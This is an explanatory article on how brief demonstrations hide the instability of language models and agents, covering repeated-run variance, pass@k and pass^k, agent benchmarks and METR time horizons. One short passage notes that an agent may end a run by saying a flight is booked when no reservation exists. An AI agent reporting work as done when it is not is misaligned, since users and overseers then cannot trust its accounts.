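# How short, fluent AI performance can hide instability over time, and why people over-trust it

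## What can a short look at an AI system show, and what does it leave out?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They answer questions, write software and, when connected to other programs, carry out tasks such as booking a flight. Users usually judge these systems from a few short exchanges, and published test scores often rest on little more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment. Such evidence can show what a system is able to do, but it shows much less about whether the system will do the same tomorrow, over longer tasks, or when someone words the request differently.

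### One photograph, one number

People with diabetes who inject insulin at mealtimes have to estimate how much carbohydrate is on the plate. Some apps now pass a photograph of the meal to a language model and display its estimate. Suppose a user photographs a plate of paella, and within seconds the app shows the ingredients and a figure in grams. The answer is clear, quick and possibly right. What the user has not seen is:

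- another run: the figure the model returns for the same photograph a minute later;
- a longer run: what happens when that figure feeds a dose calculation, and the dose feeds a plan for the rest of the day;
- another setting: the figure for the same paella photographed from across the table.

Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* describes its author's own preprint, which had not yet been peer reviewed. The author sent 13 meal photographs to four models, more than 500 times each, with the same prompt and the lowest available randomness setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates for the paella ranged from 55 g to 484 g of carbohydrate. At one unit of insulin per 10 g, that is a difference of 42.9 units, which the author calls potentially fatal. The paella was the worst case. On the median photograph, the standard deviation of the estimates was 11.0% of their mean for Gemini 2.5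 Pro and 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single figure from Claude was therefore probably close to what Claude usually returned, while one from Gemini 2.5 Pro might not have been, and a user who saw only one figure from each couldn't tell which model was more consistent.

The effect of a changed setting is harder to isolate because, in ordinary use, answers also vary from run to run. *An AI Odyssey Part 2 Prompting Peril* (2026) describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same question about OpenAI's programming interface. One got a no and the other a yes. Differences in their wording, account settings or earlier conversations may have mattered, but rerunning either prompt unchanged might also have flipped the answer.

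Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, designed a study that separates the two sources. They took 20 meals and used two photographs of each, which differed in camera angle or in the arrangement of the dishes, and sent every photograph 60 times to GPT-4o and to GPT-5.1. Call the two photographs A and B, a single estimate from each Y_A and Y_B, and the long-run average estimates μ_A and μ_B. If the random part of each estimate is independent of the other, the expected squared difference between two single estimates splits into parts that simply add:

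E[(Y_A − Y_B)²] = (μ_A − μ_B)² + Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B)

The squared gap between the averages measures sensitivity to the photograph, and the two variances measure instability from run to run. With invented averages of 60 g and 70 g, and a standard deviation of 5 g for each photograph, the sum is 100 + 25 + 25 = 150. Two single estimates would then typically differ by about 12 g, and two thirds of the squared difference would come from the change of photograph. Averaging many answers about one photograph would shrink the 50 but not the 100. GPT-5.1 varied more overall than the older GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues trace the increase mainly to the change of photograph. Run-to-run variation was similar in the two models.

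### How a model writes, and what makes it an agent

A language model produces text one word piece, or *token*, at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called "temperature" controls how often the draw lands on less probable tokens. The NHS library help page *Why can generative AI tools be inconsistent in their responses* describes temperature as the degree of randomness in the output. Even at temperature zero, where the software should always take the most probable token, small differences in the arithmetic on shared servers can change the result.

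Each token becomes part of the input for everything after it, so a single sampled token can change the rest of the answer. Diabettech reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's output listed "deli meat" in 17.4% of runs on a photograph of a plain cheese sandwich. Once those words are in the text, the model generates the rest as a continuation of a description of a meat sandwich.

The same process explains why the writing stays smooth when the content goes wrong. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit a vast body of human text, and later training adjusts it towards answers that suit some further goal. Grammar, tone and layout recur in nearly all of that text, but the carbohydrate content of one particular sandwich does not. A sentence that puts the sandwich at 28 g is as well formed as one that puts it at 40 g, and the model can assign high probability to either. *Fluency*, meaning how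 smooth, well-formed and easy to read an output is, is therefore weak evidence that the figure is right. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of an AI company, said of language models in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, "they're not truth engines. They're plausibility engines." That is a little too strong, since true continuations are often also the probable ones, which is why models answer a great many questions correctly. But when a model has little to go on, it starts making factual errors long before it makes grammatical ones.

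An *agent* is a language model in a loop with tools. The software around the model, its *harness*, supplies instructions and a set of possible actions. When the model writes a command, such as one to search for flights on Friday, the harness executes it, appends the result to the text, and has the model continue. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. The same model in a different harness is, for practical purposes, a different system. The computing set-up also affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least generous set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of technical work at the command line. The leading models' scores on such tests often differ by less than that.

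Agents widen the gap between what an observer reads and what has happened. An agent may end a run by saying that the flight is booked, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Length also matters for agents in a way it doesn't for a single question, because each step builds on earlier results. A wrong date in step three can spoil everything after it.

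### Terms

The research literature uses several of these words loosely. The meanings below are the ones that apply throughout.

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Run, replay | One complete attempt at a task; a replay is a fresh attempt at the same task under the same conditions |
| Capability | What a system can do at least some of the time |
| Consistency | How far repeated runs of one task agree with each other, whether they are right or wrong |
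| Reliability | How dependably a system succeeds across runs, lengths and conditions |
| Horizon | The length of a task or interaction, in steps, turns or the time a skilled person would need |
| Context shift | A change of wording, role, tools or setting that should not change the right behaviour |
| Drift | A gradual change in a model's behaviour within one long interaction |
| Over-trust | Expecting or relying on better performance than the system delivers; the opposite error is under-trust |
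| Calibration | Agreement between stated or felt confidence and the actual rate of being right |

The words "should not" matter in the definition of a context shift because some changes to a request call for a different response. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A system that handles only one of the two has a problem. A customer who asks to cancel from next January, however, has made a different request, so a different response is correct. Their definition of "reliability" is also broader than the table's. It includes whether an agent's confidence matches its results, and they pair it with a measure of how much harm the agent's failures cause.

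An AI system can give stable answers that are wrong. For the cheese sandwich, the correct value on the bread packet was 40 g. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned about 28 g in all 510 runs, with almost no spread, so it was consistently about 12 g too low. GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g and varied a great deal, so it was both wrong and unstable. Repeated runs would have exposed GPT-5.4's instability, but finding Claude's error required checking its answer against the packet. Wang and colleagues did not compare the estimates with true values, so their study measured only spread.

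Variation can also be harmless, because two different searches can end at the same correct answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents repeatedly on identical question-answering tasks and found an average of 2.0 to 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model. Such differences will matter to an auditor who has to certify the procedure, but may not matter to someone who only wants the answer.

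The models' confidence scores were not a useful guide to accuracy either. The prompt in the Diabettech study asked for a score on every food item, and all four models gave one. The correlation between score and accuracy ranged from −0.01 to −0.17, so higher scores went with no better or slightly worse accuracy.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two AI systems take a test of 100 tasks. System A passes the same 80 tasks on every run and fails the same 20. System B has an 80% chance of passing each task, independently on every run. A always scores 80, while B averages 80 and usually scores between 72 and 88, so one run is not enough to tell them apart.

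| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score on one run | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks whose result changes between two runs | 0 | about 32 |
| Tasks passed at least once in five runs | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Tasks passed in all five runs | 80% | about 33% |

The last line is 0.8 to the fifth power, which is 0.328. Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k runs as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k. The gap between the two is zero for A and large for B.

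A second run is enough to expose the difference if somebody compares the results task by task. A's results stay the same, while with B about 64 tasks pass twice, 4 fail twice and 32 switch. Comparing totals doesn't reveal this, because over many runs A and B both average 80%. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* sensibly advises developers to track pass rates over batches of runs because single runs are noisy, but those batch averages would not separate A from B. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score consistency per task. They compute (2p − 1)² from each task's pass rate p and average over tasks, so a task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1 and a task it passes half the time scores 0. Over many runs, A scores 1 and B scores 0.36.

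A user could learn to work with A because its failures are confined to particular tasks. After enough experience, the user can keep those 20 tasks back and hand over the other 80 without checking. With B, the user can learn only the overall failure rate and has to check every answer with the same care.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this sort of learning in a simple online game with 25 paid workers per condition. Workers inspected objects on an assembly line and either accepted an AI's verdict or pressed a button to compute the right one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for computing. In some conditions, the AI was wrong only on objects of one kind, such as small circles. The share of workers making the best choice in these conditions rose with practice towards 100%, even when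 the AI was wrong on only some objects of that kind. In another condition, the AI was wrong on 85% of the objects of one kind and 15% of all others, and the share stayed close to 50%.

In the game, a worker who has learned A's pattern accepts 80 verdicts, computes the other 20, and earns $3.20 per hundred objects. A worker who accepts all of B's verdicts earns $3.20 and loses $3.20, for a net of zero. When mistakes cost that much, an assistant that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing unless the user can tell which verdicts are wrong.

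People who know an AI's weakness can change the situation that triggers it, as well as avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes players of a strategy game whose AI had a planted fault. In one case, the AI stopped attacking if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere and then switch the AI on. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may be a better partner.

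A's advantage depends on its 20 failures sharing a recognisable pattern, and Bansal and colleagues found that performance already dropped when the pattern took two rules to describe instead of one. B can be the better tool when answers are easy to check. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run B five times and keep whatever passes, which solves nearly every task, while A will never solve its 20. Real systems fall somewhere between A and B, with pass rates that differ from task to task. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it works unattended.

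### Two separate claims

The worry about short demonstrations is both that they are a poor guide to an AI system's stability and that people infer more stability from them than they support.

Instability and over-trust can each occur without the other. A system might be very unstable while its users know it, ask five times, and treat any single answer as one sample from a range of possible answers. Or a system might be 80% correct throughout, so that its first few answers predict its later ones well, while its users come away expecting 99%.

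The carbohydrate study tested only the AI systems and includes no data on what users do with the estimates, so it can't show whether people over-trust them. In the comments under the Diabettech post, one reader objected that nobody who has never eaten 480 g of carbohydrate should enter that figure into an insulin pump, while the author told another reader that people trust such figures blindly. The objection is fair for the 484 g estimate, which many users would catch, but the sandwich estimate that is always 12 g short would be much harder to notice. Testing whether people over-trust an AI system requires measuring both what they expect of it after a short look and what the same system then does.

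## Does the same system give the same answer when asked again?

The same system often gives a different answer when asked again, even when the user changes nothing. When researchers graded repeated runs of everyday computer tasks, strong agents passed some attempts and failed others on about a quarter of the tasks.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of the variation is there by design, because the software draws each token at random. If z_i is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

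p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 84%, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 60%. As T approaches zero, it approaches 100%. Rare differences add up over a long answer. If two runs had a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, they would produce the same 200 tokens only 13% of the time.

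Even at temperature zero, where the system should always choose the top-scoring token, commercial services can return different texts for the same request. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. His explanation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Every score a language model computes depends on many long sums, and rounding affects all of them.

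The order in which a graphics chip adds numbers can depend on how many users' requests the server processes together, as a *batch*, to save time. With a large batch, every core has enough work if it computes whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, spreads the pieces over the cores and adds up the partial totals. According to a popular theory, the order varies because chips add numbers in whatever order their parallel cores happen to finish. That can't be the full explanation, because Thinking Machines Lab ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time.

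The last digits of the scores then come out slightly different. This usually has no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from different text. The answer a user gets therefore depends partly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a model anyone can download. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

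The lab then rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. In one of them, the new code always cuts 1,000 items into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas in the usual code the number of pieces depends on how many cores it needs to fill. With the new code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It was slower in a test on a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the better of two versions, up from 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models, that builds on the same work.

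Identical answers can still be wrong. Claude's estimates for the cheese sandwich were consistent but incorrect. The experiment compared the texts but did not check their accuracy, and both versions of the birthplace are true because Queens is part of New York City. Deterministic software makes a model repeat one of its possible answers, whether or not that answer is correct. This helps engineers a lot when they need to trace a fault or reproduce a test. For an ordinary user, it may even remove a useful warning, because someone who asks twice and gets two different answers learns that the answer is uncertain. Even with this software, a user who photographs the sandwich again or adds a comma to the question has sent a new request and may get a different answer.

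### Counting successes over several runs

Researchers who care about quality therefore grade each run and count the successes. They usually report pass@k (at least one success in k runs) or pass^k (success in all k). Chen and colleagues at OpenAI brought pass@k into general use in 2021 with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Pass@k suits programmers who can test every attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with *τ-bench*, a test in which agents serve customers under a written policy. An airline needs its agent to succeed every time, because it can't run the agent several times on a customer's booking and keep the best result.

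If a task has a known chance p of success on each independent run, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. In practice nobody knows p. Testers run the task n times, observe c successes, and work out what would happen if they drew k of those n runs at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula subtracts from 1 the share of draws that contain only failures, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. With ten runs and six successes, there are 120 possible draws of three. Four contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 96.7%, and pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%. Using the observed rate of 0.6 in the simpler formulas would give 93.6% and 21.6%. On average, this shortcut understates the gap between the two measures, which makes the system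 look more consistent than it is.

Testers do this calculation for each task, then average the results. They can't start from the average pass rate, because two systems with the same average can have very different pass^k values, as systems A and B did.

### The same errand three times

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 errands of the kind people give to a personal assistant, such as checking a bill or planning a trip. They derived the tasks from more than 10 million real requests and set them in workspaces with a median of 188 files, some outdated or contradictory. They tested all but one pairing of 12 models and five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task at each level, for a total of 53,100 runs. The foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, led the study, though the choice of harness made little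 difference to average scores.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, passing 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts in 75.1% of cases and all three in 48.8%. A case is one task in one harness at one effort level. These three percentages determine how often it passed exactly once or exactly twice. The last column of the table shows the results for a hypothetical system with the same 62.5% chance of passing every task.

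| Result of three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% chance on every task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three pass | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Two pass | about 14.8% | 43.9% |
| One passes | about 11.5% | 26.4% |
| None passes | 24.9% | 5.3% |

The imaginary system would pass at least once in 94.7% of cases and have mixed results in 70%. Astra had mixed results in only 26% of cases and got the same grade on all three attempts in the other 74%. Astra is therefore closer to system A, which always fails the same tasks, than to system B, which fails at random. Averaged over all 59 pairings of model and harness, 44.4% of cases passed on a single attempt, 61.2% passed at least once in three attempts and 28.2% passed all three times, which leaves 33% with mixed results.

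This makes a single demonstration of Astra more informative than one of system B. By the same arithmetic, once Astra has passed a task, it has about an 86% chance of passing a second attempt, compared with 62.5% for an untried task. After a failure, the chance is only about 23%. Someone who watches the agent complete an errand is therefore right to expect that it would probably do so again. But roughly one repeat in seven would fail, and the first run may show no sign of this.

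Three attempts are too few to show that a task is perfectly stable, however. Suppose Astra had a 90% chance of success on about two thirds of the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. It would succeed on 62.5% of single attempts, at least once in three attempts on 74.9% of tasks, and all three times on 47.9%. These are almost exactly the reported figures, although no task in this example is certain to pass or fail. Over ten attempts, such a system would pass every time on only 23% of the tasks. So the data show that Astra's chances of success are mostly very high or very low, but they can't distinguish "always" from "nine times in ten", which is a large difference for someone who plans to run the same task every morning.

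Average scores hide nearly all of this variation. For most pairings of model and harness, the score over all tasks changed by only a few percentage points between the three rounds of attempts (median standard deviation 2.0 points), because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Models with nearly equal scores can also differ in consistency. In OpenClaw, Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 48.7% of single attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 49.3%, but Muse Wonder Full passed all three attempts in 24.3% of cases and Claude in 32.3%.

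### How much of this is strict grading?

An attempt in this benchmark passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, so missing one item counts the same as missing them all. In one task, the user asks for a short note recommending a place for dinner that evening. The note must rule out the restaurants that almost fit and name the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing. An old web page lists one restaurant as open, but the owner has emailed that it is closed for a private party. Another restaurant has two branches, and the free table is at the more distant one. Two of the guests have allergies.

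Across all the models, 522 of 531 attempts (98%) chose the right restaurant, but only 152 (28.6%) met all nine criteria. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name all five required sources: the group chat, the calendar, a file of past receipts, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. The user had asked for the files, so an answer that leaves some out is incomplete, but most people would still call it a success if it chose the right restaurant. The pass rate for this task therefore mostly measures how fully the agents cited their sources.

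Small habits, such as not naming sources, can also look like instability. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, failed only because it didn't name its sources in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness, but in only one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria on naming sources and outdated information, Astra's single-attempt pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. Some of its mixed cases would presumably become clean passes too. The automated judge also adds some variation. When it repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

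The problem would remain even under lenient grading. In a task about freight charges, 214 of 531 submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, an error no reasonable user would accept.

A benchmark that doesn't use an AI judge shows similar inconsistency. *MacAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents on Mac tasks, such as reading a version number in one program and setting a reminder in another. A fixed script checks the files and settings at the end of each run, so the same final state always gets the same grade. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* reports that the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, solved 73.7% of the 676 tasks on the first try. Over four tries, it solved 85.2% at least once and 58.6% every time, so 26.6% of tasks had mixed results, which inconsistent grading can't explain. If every task had the same 73.7% chance of success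 on each try, it would have solved about 99.5% at least once and 29.5% every time. The share of tasks with mixed results is about the same as Astra's, despite an older model, different tasks and a different grading method, though making four attempts instead of three gives each task one more chance to come out mixed.

Some of the steady successes may be due more to preparation than to the model. OpenClaw comes with "skills", ready-made instructions for common chores. On tasks that a skill covered, Claude passed 89.4% in OpenClaw and 55.9% in a basic set-up. On tasks without a matching skill, this advantage largely disappeared, and five of the eight models did worse in OpenClaw than in the basic set-up. These are single-attempt rates, so they don't show directly that skills make an agent steadier. But a vendor's demonstration of a chore that a skill covers is a poor guide to how the agent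 will do on chores without one.

### The same question in other words

People rarely repeat a request word for word. They change a name or a number, or reorder a sentence, and expect the system to handle the change. A model's answers may vary more with these changes than when the same prompt is repeated. Earlier studies found that even typos or extra spaces can change performance on many tasks.

*MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on high-school mathematics problems and on variants that changed the names, settings and variables but kept the numerical structure and answers. Accuracy fell on the variants, by 9–11% for smaller models and measurably for stronger ones. Run-to-run variation alone would raise scores about as often as it lowered them, so a consistent fall suggests that the wording matters. One possible reason is that the models were trained on the original problems, which have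 long been public. If so, the scores on the originals are too high, and the scores on the variants are a better guide to how well the models would work in a tutoring app.

Measuring small failure rates on easy questions also requires an accurate answer key. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* reports that popular benchmarks contained so many wrong labels that they hid real failures. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that scores 95% may or may not be perfect, and developers can easily attribute the remaining errors to the labels. Leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems in the paper's corrected versions of fifteen benchmarks.

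*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined rewording with repeated runs. Its benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four related variants. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them, and in another it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts need no tools and only one reply, so that the results reflect the model alone and not a harness.

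The benchmark applies the two measures to whole families. Family pass@4 counts a family as solved if the model succeeds at least once, while family pass^4 requires it to succeed consistently across runs and variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly and scored 100% on family pass@4, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. The gap was far wider among the cheaper and faster models. The lowest-scoring one had a family pass^4 of 18.6%, although it succeeded at least once on nearly every family. A user who tried such a model on one question of each kind could easily conclude that it had mastered them all.

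Random errors could explain much of the drop for the best models. Consistent success on a family takes at least four right answers. A model that gets 97% of prompts right, with its errors scattered at random, would get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time, which is not far above the average of 85.8%. So the family score mainly makes a small error rate easier to see, and it is weak evidence that these models are especially sensitive to rewording. The score alone also doesn't show whether a model fails the same variant every time, which users could learn to avoid, or occasionally fails any of the four.

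The error rates are also higher than they would be on a random sample of easy everyday questions, because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts. They collected mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new prompts of the same kinds. They kept a prompt as the seed of a family only if at least one of five models then available failed it at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. This selection also favours newer models to some extent, because the prompts target the weaknesses of older ones. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes significant progress by frontier models over the previous six months, and part of that progress may come from this selection.

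Google also makes some of the models that the benchmark ranks, and two of the five models used to choose the prompts were its own. It has published only about 20% of the prompts, so outsiders can check only part of the ranking. Google has good reason to withhold the rest, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, perhaps because further reasoning can't recover a detail the model misread in the picture. Someone who has found a model dependable on written questions therefore has little reason to expect the same on questions that include a photograph.

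## How does the chance of success fall as a task gets longer?

Small error rates compound over the steps of a long task. If a task requires every step to succeed, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went, the chance of completing all H steps is p^H.

| Number of steps | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
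| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The first agent's chance of finishing drops to one half at about 69 steps and the second's at about 693. If someone watches each agent do one ten-step task, both will finish without an error about nine times out of ten, so the observer will usually see no difference between them. On a 500-step task, the first agent almost always fails and the second succeeds more often than not.

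If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the whole task falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. When errors are rare, it reaches 50% after roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. If the original error rate was 1% or less, that improvement adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps.

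Steps are harder to count in real work. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) measure a task's horizon in decisions or actions. They distinguish it from context length, which is how much text a model can process at once, and from long-term memory, which keeps information available across steps or sessions. A model with a short context can get through a long task if its harness summarises the earlier work, and a model with a huge context may still start every session with no memory of previous ones. They use "horizon gap" to mean how far an agent's dependability on long tasks lags behind the model's skill at single steps.

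Two tasks with the same number of steps can also differ in how much each step depends on the one before. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a hundred independent renamings in a program with a database change that must then pass through storage, interface and client. The renamings are more work, but an error in one need not affect the others.

The research organisation METR avoids the counting by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

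### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the step arithmetic to METR's human minutes. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. With a failure rate of λ per minute, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

Success is 50% when λt = −ln 0.5 and 80% when λt = −ln 0.8. The failure rate cancels when one length is divided by the other:

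T80 / T50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a certain time, it should therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. As a rough check, an agent with an 80% chance of success on each of three tasks in a row has a 51% chance of completing all three. By the same formula, the length for 90% success is about a seventh of the 50% length, and the length for 99% is about a seventieth.

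The 50% length works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The chance of finishing an hour's work is the same whether it is treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. If the model is right, long tasks probably consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and agents rarely recover from a failed part.

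Ord offered this as a rough description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, had a 50% chance of success on 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of those lengths is 0.25, which he considered close enough to the predicted 0.322 given the noise in the data.

### What METR's curves show

METR calls these lengths *time horizons*. Its current suite has 228 tasks, which take people between about a second and more than 20 hours. For most of them, METR pays professionals to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies mainly on experts' estimates. Each AI agent then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

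chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls around it. Solving for 80% gives T80 = h × (1/4)^(1/β). Ord's ratio of 0.32 would need a β of about 1.2. A smaller β means a flatter curve, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones.

METR (2026) defines the time horizon as the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. AIs are usually much faster than people on tasks they solve, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours.

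Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, the longest METR had measured by March 2026. METR's published adjustments imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.10, less than a third of what it would be if the failure rate were constant. The next table compares this result with those from other ways of treating the same data; values marked "about" are calculated from percentages METR gives.

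| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original 2025 estimate | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Opus 4.6, unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min | 0.12 |
| Opus 4.6, corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
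| Opus 4.6, same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 0.19 |

Part of the flatness comes from how the curve is fitted. METR's formula makes success on very short tasks almost certain, but agents occasionally fail even trivial ones. A steep curve fits those failures very badly, so even a few of them make the fitted curve flatter. To test this, METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve for Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the agent's record had improved.

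Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because they group together tasks that actually differ in length. METR thinks 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the truth. Correcting for this noise still leaves the ratio at about half of Ord's prediction, though METR treats the correction as very uncertain. The fit with a common slope best predicted results on held-out groups of tasks, and its ratio is also well below 0.32.

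The disagreement grows at the levels of reliability that most work needs. The standard fit for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, while a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon gives about 10 minutes. Neither figure is a measurement. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

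### What a flatter curve can mean

One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton tested this with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), in which s sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes over time: it is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. He found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of about 0.15 between the 80% and 50% horizons. In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate. He also noted that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's formula gives, although the two fit the data about equally well.

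But the same flat curve can appear when the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The average success rate is 80% at about 40 minutes and 50% at about 3 hours, a ratio of 0.22. The average falls quickly at first because the hard tasks fail. At longer lengths, nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks, whose success rate declines slowly. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

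There is good evidence that tasks of equal length differ in this way. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR gave it a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, but that didn't mean it had an even chance of success on each two-hour task. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern on everyday errands.

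The kind of task matters as well as its length. According to the post *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that were one to two hours long and on none that were two to four hours long. If the failure rate were constant, 60% success at an hour and a half would mean 36% at three hours. The drop to zero suggests that the longer tasks required something different, or that there were too few of them to give a stable result.

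Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curve alone can't show how the failure rate changes during a task. Whenever METR's formula gives a ratio of 0.25 or less, exactly the same curve could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or from tasks whose failure rates rise as the work goes on. Hamilton's values of k therefore describe the whole collection of tasks and may not describe what happens during any one of them.

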